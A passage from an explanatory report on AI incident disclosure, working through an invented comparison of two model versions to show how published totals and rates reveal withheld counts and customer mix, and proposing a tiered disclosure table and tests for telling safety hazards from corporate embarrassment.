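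For incident data, a hash could prove in a lawsuit that a company knew about a fault by a certain date. That makes hashes useful to customers and regulators, but a company that expects to be sued may prefer not to create such proof. A regulator might therefore have to require hashes.

### Applying the methods to versions A and B

In the invented comparison of two AI versions, A had 40 incidents in 1,000,000 uses and B had 31 in 250,000. Suppose competing companies make A and B, and a safety institute holds both companies' records, along with a written account of each incident. Some accounts describe how an attacker tricked the model.

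If B's maker persuades the institute to withhold B's count, but the institute still publishes the total of 71 and A's count of 40, anyone can subtract to find that B's count is 31. Withholding A's count as well would stop customers and the rest of the public from working this out. A's maker, which competes with B's, could still do so because it knows its own count.

To hide B's count from A's maker too, the institute would have to withhold the total or include in it other versions whose counts A's maker doesn't know. It also couldn't publish both B's number of uses and its incident rate, because 250,000 uses at 124 incidents per million gives 31 incidents.

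Published rates can reveal a company's mix of customers in a similar way. A's rates per million uses are 40 overall, 20 for easy uses and 220 for hard ones. From these three figures, a competitor can calculate the share of A's uses that are easy:

(220 − 40) ÷ (220 − 20) = 0.9

The competitor learns that nine in ten of A's uses are easy even if the institute never publishes how many uses there were. Partnership on AI describes a similar danger in research, where a student reconstructs a withheld system from the parts an organization thought were safe to publish.

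Withholding B's count would in any case be a poor decision, because customers need it and attackers could do little with it. A better division might look like this:

| Field | Public, including rivals | Vetted researchers | Auditor and regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and dates of use | Full | Full | Full |
| Incidents and total uses | Full | Full | Full |
| Easy and hard uses | One adjusted comparison | Full, under an agreement | Full |
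| Written accounts | Category of cause | Attack instructions removed | Full |
| Hash of the whole record | Published at once | Published at once | Checked against the record |

Customers need the numbers of incidents and uses to see how often each version goes wrong. A's maker would probably advertise A's lower overall rate, so the institute should publish a fairer comparison beside that rate. With A's mix of easy and hard uses, B would have had 29 incidents per million uses, compared with A's 40. The institute should add that B's lower rate in this comparison could be due to chance.

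A's maker is the recipient most likely to exploit the full split between easy and hard uses, which would show what kind of customers B has. Even from the adjusted comparison, A's maker could work out that at most 57 percent of B's uses are easy, because it knows its own mix and B's rate for easy uses can't be below zero. The true figure is 40 percent. B's maker may dislike revealing that much, but the comparison corrects a misleading claim about B.

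A criminal would have little interest in the mix of customers but could use the accounts of successful attacks. Removing the attack instructions from the researchers' copies would limit the damage from a leak. Researchers would still need the mix of customers and the remaining details, because another factor, such as the user's language, might reverse the ranking again. The regulator needs everything, including the attack instructions, to check whether each company has fixed the fault it claims to have fixed.

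### Telling a hazard from an embarrassment

Companies can use safety as an excuse for secrecy. Partnership on AI acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish legitimate concerns about misuse from attempts to protect valuable technology. The same problem arises when a company wants to hide a bad result.

One useful test is whether the company would withhold the same field if the result were favorable. Suppose B's maker withholds its count of 31 incidents, saying it is too dangerous to publish, then announces a year later that the count has fallen to 12. The company would need to explain why the count was dangerous to publish at 31 but not at 12.

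A company could sometimes honestly publish a good security result and withhold a bad one, because criminals can use the news that attackers hijacked a model in half of all tests but not the news that attackers always failed. But if the company did this regularly, customers and criminals would learn to treat silence as bad news, and withholding the figure would protect less than the company hoped. It would do better to decide before each test which fields it will publish and how long it will delay them.

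An outsider should also be able to review the decision. The reviewer needs to see the withheld material and the company's reasons, and must be free to disagree in public. Partnership on AI suggests that researchers report any edits a company made to their papers, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. The reviewer should also recheck old decisions, because a good reason for secrecy may stop applying.

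Suppose a reviewer reads the accounts of B's 30 incidents on hard uses and finds that 26 describe a trick that no longer works on any version in use. B's maker may still have good reason to withhold the other four, but it can't use security as a reason to withhold the 26.
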